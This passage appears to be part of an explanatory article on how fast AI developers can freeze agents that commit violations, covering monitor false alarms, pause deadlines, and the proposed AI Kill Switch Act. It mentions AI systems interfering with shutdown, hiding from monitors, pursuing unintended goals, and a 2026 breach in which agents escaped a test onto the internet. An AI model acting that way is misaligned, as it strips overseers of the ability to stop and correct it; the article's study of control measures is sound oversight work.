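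Stopping a violation can take longer when it is unclear who has the authority to act. According to the paper, AI developers' published safety frameworks mention a power to pause or restrict a model but don't name who holds it. Companies may have decided this internally, and a drill would quickly show whether responders know who has that power.

The paper also suggests that auditors receive regular figures on the time from alert to intervention, with only aggregated or redacted versions made public. These figures would be useful, but they leave out violations that never trigger an alert, so a company could report excellent times while missing most of its agents' violations. The share of planted violations that responders froze within a deadline would be harder to misread.

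### The cost of needless freezes

A developer can always shorten its time to freeze by stopping jobs on weaker evidence. If every alert in the earlier example of 1,000 runs had automatically stopped a run, 44 of the 59 stops would have been unnecessary.

Giving reviewers time to clear false alerts reduces that number. Suppose they can clear half of them within ten minutes and 90% within 30. A ten-minute deadline would then cause 22 needless pauses, and a 30-minute deadline only four or so. But with the longer deadline, a real violation that reviewers are still unsure about could run for 20 minutes longer. The better deadline depends on how disruptive a pause is. A pause that saves the agent's work is much less disruptive than ending a week-long run, so developers who make pauses less disruptive can pause sooner.

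Frequent needless stops may eventually weaken the controls, because teams that keep losing work have a reason to ask for exemptions, which lower coverage, or for a less sensitive monitor.

AIR flagged none of the 85 safe tasks in its test, so its false alarm rate is at most about 3.5% if the tasks were independent. However, the browser agent completed only eight of its 35 tasks, which means many of the runs were not examples of normal successful work. The checks also made safe tasks take 44% longer in the simulated home and 40% longer in the browser. A report on time to freeze should therefore include the number of needless freezes and the slowdown of ordinary work.

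### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require some AI companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to write the rules. Companies would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

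The bill applies to systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing power. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The department could revise these definitions. Covered incidents include interfering with a shutdown instruction, hiding from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

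After determining that such an incident has occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. An appeal would not suspend the order. Penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

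The bill is strongest on the last of the five intervals. The department would have to verify the shutdown itself, through an audit, operating data, an inspection or other forensic work, rather than rely on the company's confirmation. Such a check might have found OpenAI's remaining checkpoint before 29 July.

The bill is weaker on speed. It requires a company to act on an order "as soon as practicable", with no limit in minutes or hours, and does not itself require drills. The Secretary would also have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, which adds time between the alert and the decision. The 15-day reporting period begins only when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company does not have to report incidents it fails to detect.

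The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, because covered incidents have to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and used a model that OpenAI had not released. Whether the exclusion would apply is arguable, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents loose on the internet don't fit that definition well. Customers could also already use a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. Still, all of the known attacks of 2026 began in testing, which is the setting the exclusion covers.

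The U.S. House of Representatives lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. In late November it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. Otherwise, he would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where he will hold the fourth-ranking post in the Democratic majority's leadership.
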